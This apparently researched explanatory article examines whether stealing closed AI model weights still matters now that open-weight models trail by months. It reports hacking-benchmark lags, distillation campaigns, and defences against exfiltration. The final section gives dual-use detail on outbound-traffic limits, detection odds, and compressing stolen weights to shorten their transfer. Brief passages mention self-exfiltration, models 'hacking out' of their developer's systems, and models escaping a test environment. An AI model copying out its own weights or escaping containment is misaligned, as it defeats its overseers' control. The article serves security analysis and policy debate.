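# Weight theft and open-weight models: whether stolen weights still give an attacker an advantage

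## Model weights, open release and theft

The weights of an AI model are the numbers, set by training, that determine what the model does. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, has billions or trillions of them, and anyone with a complete copy can run the model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, while others keep them secret and sell access to the model. The strongest models belong to companies that keep their weights secret, so security researchers worry about weight theft (also called weight exfiltration), which means copying a developer's secret weights without permission. But published models have become very good, and people now disagree about how much such a theft would matter, because an attacker who can download a strong model for free may have little reason to steal a slightly stronger one.

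### How training produces weights

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for each token that might come next. It does this through a very long series of multiplications and additions, with a few simple functions in between. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. They start out random, so the model's predictions are worthless at first.

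In pre-training, the developer runs trillions of tokens of text through the model. After each batch, an algorithm calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would have made the correct next token more likely, and shifts the weight a little in that direction. Over many steps, the weights come to hold the model's knowledge of grammar, facts and programming. RAND, a US research organisation that has studied how to protect weights, describes them as the parameters that "encode the core capabilities" of a model.

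Pre-training yields a model that continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. Post-training then adjusts the same weights. The developer may train the model on examples of good answers, or use reinforcement learning, in which software or people score the model's attempts at tasks and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Refusals of dangerous requests come mostly from this stage. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, concluded that a growing share of the model's skill also comes from post-training. A copy of the finished weights contains the results of both stages.

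To run a model, a process called inference, the operator loads its weights into the memory of specialised chips and supplies some text. The chips compute one token, add it to the text and repeat the process for the next. Inference doesn't change the weights, so a copy will behave the same in five years as it does today. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, about the capacity of a laptop's drive. To use a copy, the holder also needs the model's architecture, which specifies how the computation uses the weights.

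### Closed and open release

A closed-weight model runs on computers that its developer controls or rents. Customers send text through a website or a programming interface (API) and receive text back. The developer can therefore use safeguards such as refusal training, filters, monitoring, and bans for accounts that break the rules. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic, the company behind Claude, banned and reported accounts that had misused its models. Anthropic could do this because the requests passed through its own systems.

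An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer publishes. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is a leading example, and OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind also have open-weight models. The developer may still keep the training data and code private.

In a 2024 report, NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, described what outsiders can do once they have a model's weights. They can customise the model by training it further on their own data, compressing it or merging it with other models, all with much less money and expertise than a new model would take. They can keep it, because the developer has no way to recall a copy. They can also run it on their own choice of machines, where the developer sees neither the questions nor the answers, which is useful both to hospitals protecting patient records and to criminals.

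People who have a model's weights can also alter its safeguards. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of a Meta model with 70 billion weights for under $200 of computing power, one of several such results cited in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). Paying customers can sometimes do the same to closed models. Zhan and colleagues removed protections from OpenAI's GPT-4 through its fine-tuning service, which let customers train the model further on their own examples. But these customers work inside the developer's systems, so the developer can notice, repair the fault and close the account, which it cannot do with a downloaded copy.

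Whether governments should restrict open release is disputed. NTIA concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, and recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor the models and act later if necessary. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that open weights seemed at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop.

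### What counts as weight theft

Someone who steals closed weights gains the same control that downloading open weights gives, but over a model its developer never meant to release. The thief might be an outside hacker or an employee, and in principle a model could copy out its own weights (self-exfiltration). Officials and journalists also use the words "stolen" and "leaked" for events in which no weights were transferred.

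People can also use a hosted model without authorisation. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model skilled at finding software vulnerabilities. According to AFP's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to Mythos AI model* (2026), Anthropic had limited the release to 40 large technology firms so that they could fix their systems before attackers found the flaws. A small group from a private online forum began using the model the same day, The Next Web reported, citing a Bloomberg investigation. The group got in through the environment of one of Anthropic's outside vendors and still had access two weeks later. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds that the group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks.

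Despite the word "leaked", none of this reporting indicates that the users copied any weights. They sent requests to a model on computers that other people ran. Anthropic could cut off their access, and they would keep only the answers they had saved.

Such access can still be valuable. In 2025 an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, left a key in a public code repository. GitGuardian, a company that looks for exposed credentials, found that the key gave access to at least 60 fine-tuned and private models, some of them unreleased, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025). For two months, anyone who found the key could have used it. Criminals also hijack companies' AI accounts and resell access to them. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, cites Google investigators who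 saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day. The advantage of stealing weights should therefore be measured against these easier ways of reaching closed models, as well as against open models.

Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, also leaves the original weights where they are. The distiller sends a model many prompts and trains its own model to produce similar answers. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the NSA, CISA and FBI warned in September 2026 that Chinese AI companies were doing this to leading American models. Senior US officials had already described the practice as "stealing". The distiller ends up with different weights that imitate some of the original's abilities, and it must supply the computing power to train them. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the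 case for export controls* notes that outsiders do not know how much of Kimi K3's ability came from distillation and how much from its developers' own ingenuity. The exact share hardly matters to the value of stolen weights, which falls if distillation helps open models catch up by any amount.

Stolen code or training methods help a rival that already has chips, data and staff to build a model and then a better one. Stolen weights give their holder a working model at once, but very little understanding of how to make the next. In October 2026 US authorities charged an OpenAI employee with trying to record audio through a device hidden in a company conference room. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* reports that, according to the defence lawyer, the charge concerned unlawful recording and there was no allegation of stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign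 state.

### The record of thefts and leaks

The best-known leak of model weights happened in March 2023, when Meta's LLaMA appeared online for anyone to download. Meta had already shared the weights with researchers who applied for access, so the leak was closer to a licence violation than to a theft. Meta published the weights of later Llama models itself.

In 2024 researchers at the security firm Wiz showed that attackers could steal models from companies that host them for customers. The researchers gained access to customers' private models and data at Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP, and reported the weaknesses, which the providers then fixed. One of them told TechTarget (*Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers*, 2024) that they had accessed "millions of confidential AI artifacts". Hosting firms' defences may differ a good deal from those around a leading developer's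 best model.

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025. The closest case since then is a pair of breaches in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for more than 10,000 business customers. Fireworks said the earlier breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, reported that the intruders had accessed weights from some customers' unfinished models. Investigators blamed the earlier breach on a financially motivated criminal group. It probably counts as a theft of some weights, but the models were incomplete and belonged to customers. No confirmed theft of a leading developer's full weights appears to have become public by early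 December 2026.

It is hard to judge how reassuring this is. A government that had stolen a model would keep quiet, and a developer might never notice the theft, or might notice and say nothing. David Lindner, a security chief at the software firm Contrast Security, said after the Mythos affair that if a random online forum could get in, China already had. That is a plausible guess, but it concerned access to the model, which is less than having a copy of it.

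### The sceptical argument

The case that all this matters less than it seems has a simple form:

1. The best open-weight models are only a short way behind the best closed ones.
2. Open-weight models already supply what attackers want from AI.
3. So the theft of closed weights adds little to the harm that attackers can do.

Moonshot acknowledges that Kimi K3 trails the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but reports that K3 did better than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. This supports premise 1 for one kind of task, though it is a developer's account of its own product. In support of premise 2, a downloaded model has no monitor attached, its holder can cheaply remove its refusals, and obtaining it is not a crime.

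*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, takes the opposite view. It argues that a thief copies a model's capabilities while "bypassing the underlying research entirely", and could wipe out what may be years of technological advantage. The two sides disagree partly because they compare theft with different alternatives. An advantage of years may be right for a state that would otherwise have to repeat the research itself, but a state that would otherwise download the best open model gains only the stolen model's lead over it.

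The dispute is over what policy analysts call marginal risk, the harm that something adds beyond what is already available. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024) sets out a framework for it, and NTIA built its report on the same idea. NTIA counts a risk of open weights as marginal only if it exceeds the risks from closed models, from other technology such as search engines, and from weights that are already public.

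The same reasoning carries over to theft. Write H(O) for the harm to expect when attackers have the open models O, along with whatever they can get from closed models through accounts, honest or hijacked. If they also steal a closed model c, the marginal risk is

H(O + c) − H(O).

Stolen weights add less potential harm as open models improve, because the harm attackers can do with open models alone gets closer to the harm they could do with the stolen model as well. But a stolen model that is only slightly better than the best open model can still add a lot of harm if it is the first able to carry out some kind of attack from start to finish.

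NTIA gave two cautions about the method. First, the existence of equally unsafe models does not make releasing another one wise. Second, researchers mostly study models that are already out, so the evidence tends to come too late to inform the decision to release them. The second problem is worse for theft, because the model most worth stealing may be one that no outsider has tested.

Premise 1 can be checked by measurement, and *How far open-weight models trail closed ones* gives the figures. Those figures may understate the gap, since a thief could take a model that its developer has not yet released. Premise 2 depends on who the attacker is and what they do with the model after downloading it. *What post-training adds to an open-weight model*, *What a thief gains over someone who downloads an open model* and *Agent swarms built on open-weight models* cover these questions.

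The conclusion also assumes that a few months' lead is worth little, which depends on how defenders would use those months (*The time defenders have before open models catch up*). The size of the threat also depends on whether a thief could get the weights out (*How weights could be stolen and how well they are protected*) and then find enough chips to use them (*The computing power needed to run a copy*).

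## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Researchers usually state the lag between open and closed models in months. They take an open model, find the older closed model that performs about as well, and count the time between their release dates. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. On a set of short hacking tasks, it did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which came out on 5 February. By this measure, the lag is 131 days, or 4.3 months.

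Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones range from about two months to about eight for models released in 2026. Most of that spread comes from choices about when two models count as equal and which tests to compare them on.

### Deciding when two models match

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a single score. For each day in that period, it took the open model with the highest score so far, found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better, and counted the days since.

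"Not significantly better" is a generous standard. To account for uncertainty in the scores, the analysts recalculated them many times from randomly resampled benchmark results, and they counted an open model as level with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When they required the open model's score to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

The lag also grows by a day for every day without a better open model and drops when one arrives, so a release-day figure favors open developers. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* plots release-day lags on another combined score, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The widest is 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, and the narrowest is 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. GLM-5.2's lag is 3.4 months because it matches GPT-5.4, from March, on this index.

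The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, uses a method from the statistics of exams, with models as the students and tasks as the questions. CAISI (2026) gives each model a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI then fits θ and δ to the actual results and puts the capabilities on a scale where each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released a day earlier, scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that GPT-5.5 solves nine times in ten, the formula predicts that V4 Pro succeeds about four times in ten. The closed model closest to V4 Pro's level was GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

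### One model, several lags

Other testers found much shorter lags for the same DeepSeek model. One was the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which looked only at hacking and published its results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026).

| Source of the estimate | Tests | Closed model that V4 Pro matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own results, as compared by CAISI | Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
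| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| AISI | 70 short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI | Simulated attack on a company network | None (it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5) | About 7 months or more |
| CAISI | Nine benchmarks in five fields | GPT-5 | About 8 months |

CAISI fixed its list of tests before it saw any results, which gives some protection against choosing tests that favour American models. It also included tests that developers were unlikely to have trained on. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On three public sets of competition maths problems, V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% and GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%. When nearly every strong model can solve the problems, the scores are little help in judging which model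 is better.

*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a similar split. Open models trailed by roughly 8 to 10 months on the eight private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on the nine public ones. Epoch AI has also seen open models do worse on private tests, and thinks it plausible that their developers tune them harder for the public ones. The private tests are probably the better guide to what a thief would gain, since the problems an attacker faces aren't in any public benchmark.

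### Hacking ability in mid-2026

AISI used two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 short tasks that cover skills such as finding software flaws, reverse engineering and cryptography. AISI rates 18 of them as suitable for someone with a technical background and little security experience, and 25 as suitable for an apprentice. The other 27 require at least three years' experience, and eight of those require more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February, at all four levels of difficulty.

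The longer test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 followed the same path as Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall it got as far as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months before GLM-5.2 came out.

AISI based its range of 4 to 7 months on these results. Its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of 6 to 10 months.

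The difference between the short tasks and the long attack has more than one possible explanation. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggests that open models can look strong yet generalise less well than closed ones (Clark, in *Import AI 465*). AISI points out that a stall may come from a lack of hacking skill or from trouble keeping a long plan going, and that the record of steps isn't enough to tell which. It also treats the network result as weaker evidence, because it had only a few simulated networks to test on.

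A lag of four months could still mean a large gap in ability. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. GLM-5.2 came out in June, but the models it matched dated from before those jumps. AISI warns that its figure for the lag doesn't predict whether open models will repeat them.

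### Kimi K3 against the strongest closed models

Kimi K3 was the first good chance to find out. Moonshot launched it on 16 July 2026 and released the weights later that month. On 23 July, before the weights were released, government testers at UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

Their main test was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, then tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns credit for each stage it reaches, from triggering a crash to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The joint team also tested K3 on The Last Ones. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by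 a wide margin* gives the ExploitBench scores to one decimal place.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws taken to arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Steps reached in The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

K3 did clearly better than GLM-5.2 and completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. The two strongest closed models completed it in six and seven out of ten. K3's one success means that it can break into a small, poorly defended network by itself, once someone has given it a foothold and told it to attack. On the browser exploits, K3 never reached the last stage, which would give an attacker control.

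The joint team switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards, such as the filters that block dangerous requests. An ordinary customer can't do that, but a thief running a stolen copy wouldn't have the filters. The closed models' scores are therefore close to what a thief would get, and may be a little low. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published two weeks earlier, the testers also switched off the filters but left the refusals that training had built into the models. A thief could try to remove those too.

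Neither government published a lag in months for K3, but CAISI's earlier assessment suggests a rough minimum of nearly three months. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 that long before K3 appeared, and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% on ExploitBench in that assessment, compared with K3's 32.2%. The comparison is loose, because GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in CAISI's assessment and 24.4% in the joint one. Still, it suggests that much of the 44-point gap between K3 and the leading models opened up in the spring and early summer of 2026, when closed models were improving very quickly.

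### Limits of the hacking tests

The joint assessment was preliminary. The testers could run only some of their usual tests on K3 because of how it was hosted. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability is based on ExploitBench alone, so they give it a wider margin of error than their estimates for the other models.

AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models it tested in the earlier study, and says it probably underestimated them slightly as a result. The underestimate could be larger for a determined attacker. Lyptus Research measured hacking ability by how long a human would need for the tasks a model can handle. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.3 Codex could manage tasks of about 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens, and 10.5 hours with ten million. Closed models benefit from bigger budgets too, so better preparation by attackers wouldn't necessarily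 shrink the gap.

The same research estimated that open models were about 5.7 months behind closed ones. It also found that the length of task the best models can handle had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024. Together, the two figures imply that the best open models could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed ones could.

The simulated networks have no defenders, no security software and no penalty for setting off alarms, and their designers deliberately included a route for the attack. All models would probably do worse against a real company with a good security team, but the effect on the gap between open and closed models is less clear. The closed models already finish most of the simulated attack, so a harder network might widen their lead, or it might stop both kinds.

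### Other assessments of K3

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, ran its own copy of K3 and reached a somewhat more favourable view of open models. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 was the first open-weight model to solve a challenge in CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks. GLM-5.2 had solved none. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on the set. Closed models first solved challenges in early 2026, only months before K3 did. Irregular concludes that the gap on some long tasks may be shrinking.

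K3 solved nothing in FrontierCyber, where models look for new flaws in real systems. Irregular thinks open models fall short mainly in reliability over long operations, and less in basic security knowledge. This agrees with AISI's finding that the lag was longer on the network attack than on the short tasks.

In *On Kimi K3*, the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz estimated from a wide range of evidence that K3 was at least four months behind the best closed models overall, with a median guess of six. He thinks the benchmarks make K3 look better than it is because Moonshot ran them all at maximum effort, which often used far more tokens than the closed models needed. He also argues that each month of lag now represents more progress, since models improve faster than they used to. A six-month gap in 2026 may cover as much progress as a longer gap did in 2025, in which case the shorter lags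 AISI measured don't show that open models are closer in ability.

Mowshowitz also quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who put K3's pre-training about eight months behind, and agrees that K3 lags more in pre-training than in post-training.

### Lags in other skills

In general ability, K3 came much closer to the best released models. The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5* reports that K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 60 for Claude Fable 5 and 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also did well on long office-style projects, though it made up more facts than its predecessor.

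CAISI's overall results for GLM-5.2 show a longer lag. Across hacking, software, science and mathematics, it performed about as well as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, which was then six months old. On the private PortBench test, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, compared with 61% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 80% for Mythos Preview, although Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

Epoch AI tested models' visual and spatial reasoning by asking them about photographs of IKEA furniture during assembly. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open models trailed by about seven months.

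The evidence is weakest for biology, because nobody seems to test open models on it in a standard way. Mowshowitz cites one test of judgement in computational biology, on which K3 beat both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. Fable 5 refused most of the questions, so its score is a poor measure of its ability, which a thief might discover by removing the refusals. The lag in this field could be anything from zero to many months.

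### The autumn releases

Abdullahi reported in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai introduced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 but held back the weights while it finished safety work. Delays like this mean a longer wait for anyone who wants to download a model, even if the lag measured from the announcement stays the same. On 16 October Epoch AI ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models on its hacking index, at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

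At the end of October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working one-click exploits for six releases before users had received the updates. Each cost roughly $1,000. Three months earlier, K3 had failed to complete any exploit on Chrome's V8. The browsers and set-ups differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that by October an open model had got past the stage where K3 stopped.

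For its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot instead removed hacking-related material from the training data and reinforcement learning tasks while keeping general coding skills, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The company said it did not want to release open weights that would advance the limits of AI hacking ability. On Moonshot's internal test, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, while a similar version without the restrictions scored 90.5%. The reduction was modest, and K3.1 Pro was still better at hacking than K3. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 4 November. The test compares two versions of one company's model, so it doesn't measure how far K3.1 Pro trails closed models.

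It is hard to find a steady trend in these estimates. AISI found that the hacking lag shrank between 2025 and mid-2026, while Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag grew slightly, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026. Epoch AI's hacking figure for October is at the upper end of AISI's range for July. Most of the evidence fits a lag of four to eight months in 2026, depending on the skill and the test. For complicated hacking, the lag is probably closer to six or seven months than to four.

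### Why open models catch up

Open models catch up partly through ordinary engineering. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, more than any earlier open model, and Mowshowitz attributes many of its gains to its size. Moonshot reports that changes to K3's design and training made it about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning computing power into ability. Developers can also watch what closed models do and copy the techniques that seem to work.

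Open-weight developers can also train on closed models' answers, a practice called distillation. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report published in September, Anthropic accuses seven Chinese labs of covertly distilling Claude through networks of fake accounts and resellers. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges, each a request and its reply, to Alibaba between May and July 2026. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million a day. Anthropic also attributes over 23 million exchanges to Moonshot in the same months and 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July.

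The labs particularly wanted Claude's reasoning, which it writes out before answering. A model trained on the full reasoning can learn the method as well as the result. Anthropic also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of passing some of their own customers' questions to Claude without telling the customers, and saving the replies as training data. In its own experiments, Anthropic found that training on fewer exchanges than these significantly improved coding, reasoning and work as an agent.

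Anthropic has a commercial interest in these accusations, and its counts come from its own investigation. The US government has made a similar complaint, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable. Anthropic's account differs slightly, as Anthropic says the great majority of the requests Moonshot relayed went to the older Opus models.

Distillation could also explain why K3 did so well on general tests and so badly on exploits. The Decoder argues that a student model can learn only from the answers its teacher gives, and Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a collection of Claude's replies would contain few good examples of how to write an exploit. It also notes that the government testers saw the closed models' full hacking ability only because they had switched the filters off. An attacker who stole the weights would get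 the skills that the filters hide.

Anthropic reports that before Z.ai released GLM-5.3, it wrote hacking puzzles and tried to get Fable to solve them so that it could train on the solutions. Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, and Z.ai eventually gave up. Its staff switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, whose safeguards they thought were weaker. So Fable's safeguards slowed the copying, but GLM-5.3 still became the best open model at hacking.

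Other evidence fits the explanation less well. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports that K3 is also far behind in mathematics, which closed models don't refuse to do. A general weakness in difficult reasoning, perhaps from poorer pre-training, would account for both gaps. CAISI found the opposite profile in GLM-5.2, which was about four months behind in hacking and about six months behind overall. One would not expect this if refusals always left open models weak in the same area.

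Anthropic warns against relying on the gaps in distilled models' skills for safety. It found that a distilled model can help someone gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the exchanges copied to train it contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. These gaps probably make distilled models worse at the most advanced attacks for a while, but don't make them harmless.

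### Models that developers have not released

The lags above all compare open models with closed models that their developers had released, at least to selected customers. A thief inside a developer's systems might find something better. Suppose that an open model appears on date t and matches a closed model released on date r. If the developer had finished the closed model i months before releasing it, the open model has reached a level that the developer reached on date r − i. The full distance is then

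(t − r) + i,

which is the lag plus the internal lead. With a lag of six months and an internal lead of two, a thief who took the newest model would be about eight months ahead of someone who downloaded the best open one.

Outsiders rarely know the size of the internal lead. Anthropic gave unusual detail in an August 2026 risk report, which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) summarises. The company had built two unreleased successors to Claude Mythos 5, which was already too sensitive for general release. Its staff used the stronger one, Model 2, heavily to write software and generate training data. Anthropic judged Model 2 noticeably better than Mythos 5 for many internal tasks, though a smaller step than Mythos Preview had been in April. Anthropic's strongest model was therefore at least two steps beyond anything the public could use, but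 that lead can't be converted into months.

A developer may also decide never to release a model. Epoch AI notes that leading closed labs don't always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, so its estimate of the lag may understate the true gap. If the leading companies kept all their new models for internal use, open models might soon match every closed model on sale. The measured lag would then fall towards zero, while the models most worth stealing could be further ahead than before.

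## How weights could be stolen and how well they are protected

To steal unreleased weights, a thief has to reach them, copy several terabytes out of a guarded data centre, and finish before anyone notices. The leading American developers defend against each of these steps. Their defences would probably stop most criminals, but a government that made the theft a priority might well succeed, and the one developer that has publicly described the limits of its defences admits this.

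### Reaching the weights

Customers use a commercial model at all hours, so its weights sit in the memory of many machines that answer requests from the internet. RAND pointed out in its 2024 report on protecting weights that this need for constant availability makes a commercial model hard to isolate.

Limiting who may use a model does not necessarily reduce the number of machines that hold its weights. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5 to the public and offers Claude Mythos 5 by invitation only. The two have identical weights, but Fable 5 runs behind more filters, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of Anthropic's report. Anyone who stole the weights of Fable 5 would therefore also have those of Mythos 5.

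Hardly anyone needs to read the weights, which makes them easier to protect. Customers need only the model's answers, and most staff only need to run it. RAND therefore favours interfaces that let people use the weights but make them hard to copy. The model's architecture, which a thief also needs, is harder to protect because it is a small amount of information that many engineers have to know. RAND also thinks a thief might be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

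A developer also depends on the companies that host its models. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that weights can't be safer than the cloud providers' systems. Anthropic's safety policy promised protection against corporate spies, and the paper argues that this includes spies at the cloud companies themselves, whom Anthropic would probably struggle to stop. Someone at Anthropic disputed this, saying the protections did cover partners' employees who have physical access to the machines but no authorised access to the weights. Outsiders can't easily settle this because it depends on controls that neither side can publish in full.

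The intruder could also be a model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists the company's own models "hacking out" of its systems among the risks it now has to defend against. OpenAI had disclosed that its models escaped a sealed test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. Escaping a test environment falls far short of copying out terabytes of weights, but a model that works as an agent inside the company is already past some of the defences that an outside hacker would have to break through.

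### Moving a very large file

RAND considers the size of the file a real help to defenders, because large transfers are easier to spot and block. Take a model with 2.8 trillion weights, the size of Kimi K3, stored at one byte each. It fills 2.8 terabytes. Suppose the developer's limits on outgoing traffic leave a thief one megabyte a second. The time needed is

time = size ÷ (compression × speed),

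which comes to 2.8 million seconds, or about 32 days. Compressing the file shortens the transfer in proportion.

| Compression | Size of the copy | Time at 1 megabyte a second | Speed limit that would stretch the transfer back to 32 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 terabytes | 32 days | 1,000 kilobytes a second |
| 16 times | 175 gigabytes | 2 days | 63 kilobytes a second |
| 100 times | 28 gigabytes | 8 hours | 10 kilobytes a second |

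If a thief can compress the weights to a sixteenth of their size, the developer would need limits on outgoing data that are 16 times tighter to get the same protection. This is difficult because a popular service has to send out a lot of data anyway. If 100 million people each receive ten pages of text a day, the service sends about three terabytes, roughly the size of the whole model. The compressed copy would be about 6% of that.

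Pictures, sound and video make the problem much worse. Half an hour of video contains more than 30,000 times as much data as ten pages of text. One remedy is to send images and video to customers from separate machines, so that the machines holding the language model send only text. In 2024 the researcher Ryan Greenblatt also proposed compressing the model's answers and setting the limit at the minimum that legitimate work then needs.

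The length of the transfer matters mainly because it gives the defender time to notice. If the defender has a chance p of noticing on any given day, a thief who needs T days stays hidden with probability

(1 − p)^T.

If the daily chance of detection is 5%, a 32-day transfer goes undetected about 19% of the time, and a two-day transfer about 90% of the time. If the daily chance is only 0.1%, a 32-day transfer goes undetected 97% of the time, and even a year-long one 69% of the time. So slowing a transfer by limiting traffic does little unless someone is monitoring that traffic. Machines that serve a language model do one predictable job, which should make unusual behaviour easier to spot, although their normal load varies a lot.

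### Compression designed for theft

Developers already compress models to run them cheaply, but the chips must unpack the weights quickly while answering requests, which limits how much the weights can be compressed. A thief can unpack the file once, slowly, and then repair some of the damage from compression with a little more training. In January 2026, researchers who dropped the speed requirement reported that thieves could shrink weights 16 to 100 times with little loss. They estimated that, for a model about the size of GPT-4, this cut the time needed for a theft from months to days.

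They tested the idea on small open-weight models, including two versions of Qwen2 from the Chinese company Alibaba. The scores below come from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects and where guessing earns about 25%. The models normally use 16 bits for each weight.

| Model | Bits per weight after compression | Approximate compression | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
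| Qwen2, 1.5 billion weights | 2.03 | 8 times | 56.5% | 55.5% |
| Qwen2, 1.5 billion weights | 1.15 | 14 times | 56.5% | 54.9% |
| Qwen2, 1.5 billion weights | 0.58 | 28 times | 56.5% | 48.4% |
| Qwen2, 7 billion weights | 3.01 | 5 times | 70.5% | 65.5% |
| Qwen2, 7 billion weights | 2.26 | 7 times | 70.5% | 61.2% |
| Qwen2, 7 billion weights | 1.5 | 11 times | 70.5% | 48.5% |

The smaller model held up well when compressed 14 times. The larger one lost much of its ability at 11 times, though it got only 50 million tokens of repair training, compared with a billion for the smaller one. The researchers reached the highest compression, 160 times, on a Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights. The weights stayed close to the originals, but the researchers didn't run full tests of what the compressed model could do. Nobody has published such a test on a model anywhere near the size of the best closed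 ones.

Two details make the threat a little smaller than the headline figures suggest. The researchers measure compression from 16 bits per weight, so if the developer already stores weights at 8 bits, the same compression makes the file only eight times smaller. The transfer in the example would then take about four days instead of two. The researchers' estimate also leaves out the computing work needed to compress the weights on the developer's own machines, which the developer might notice.

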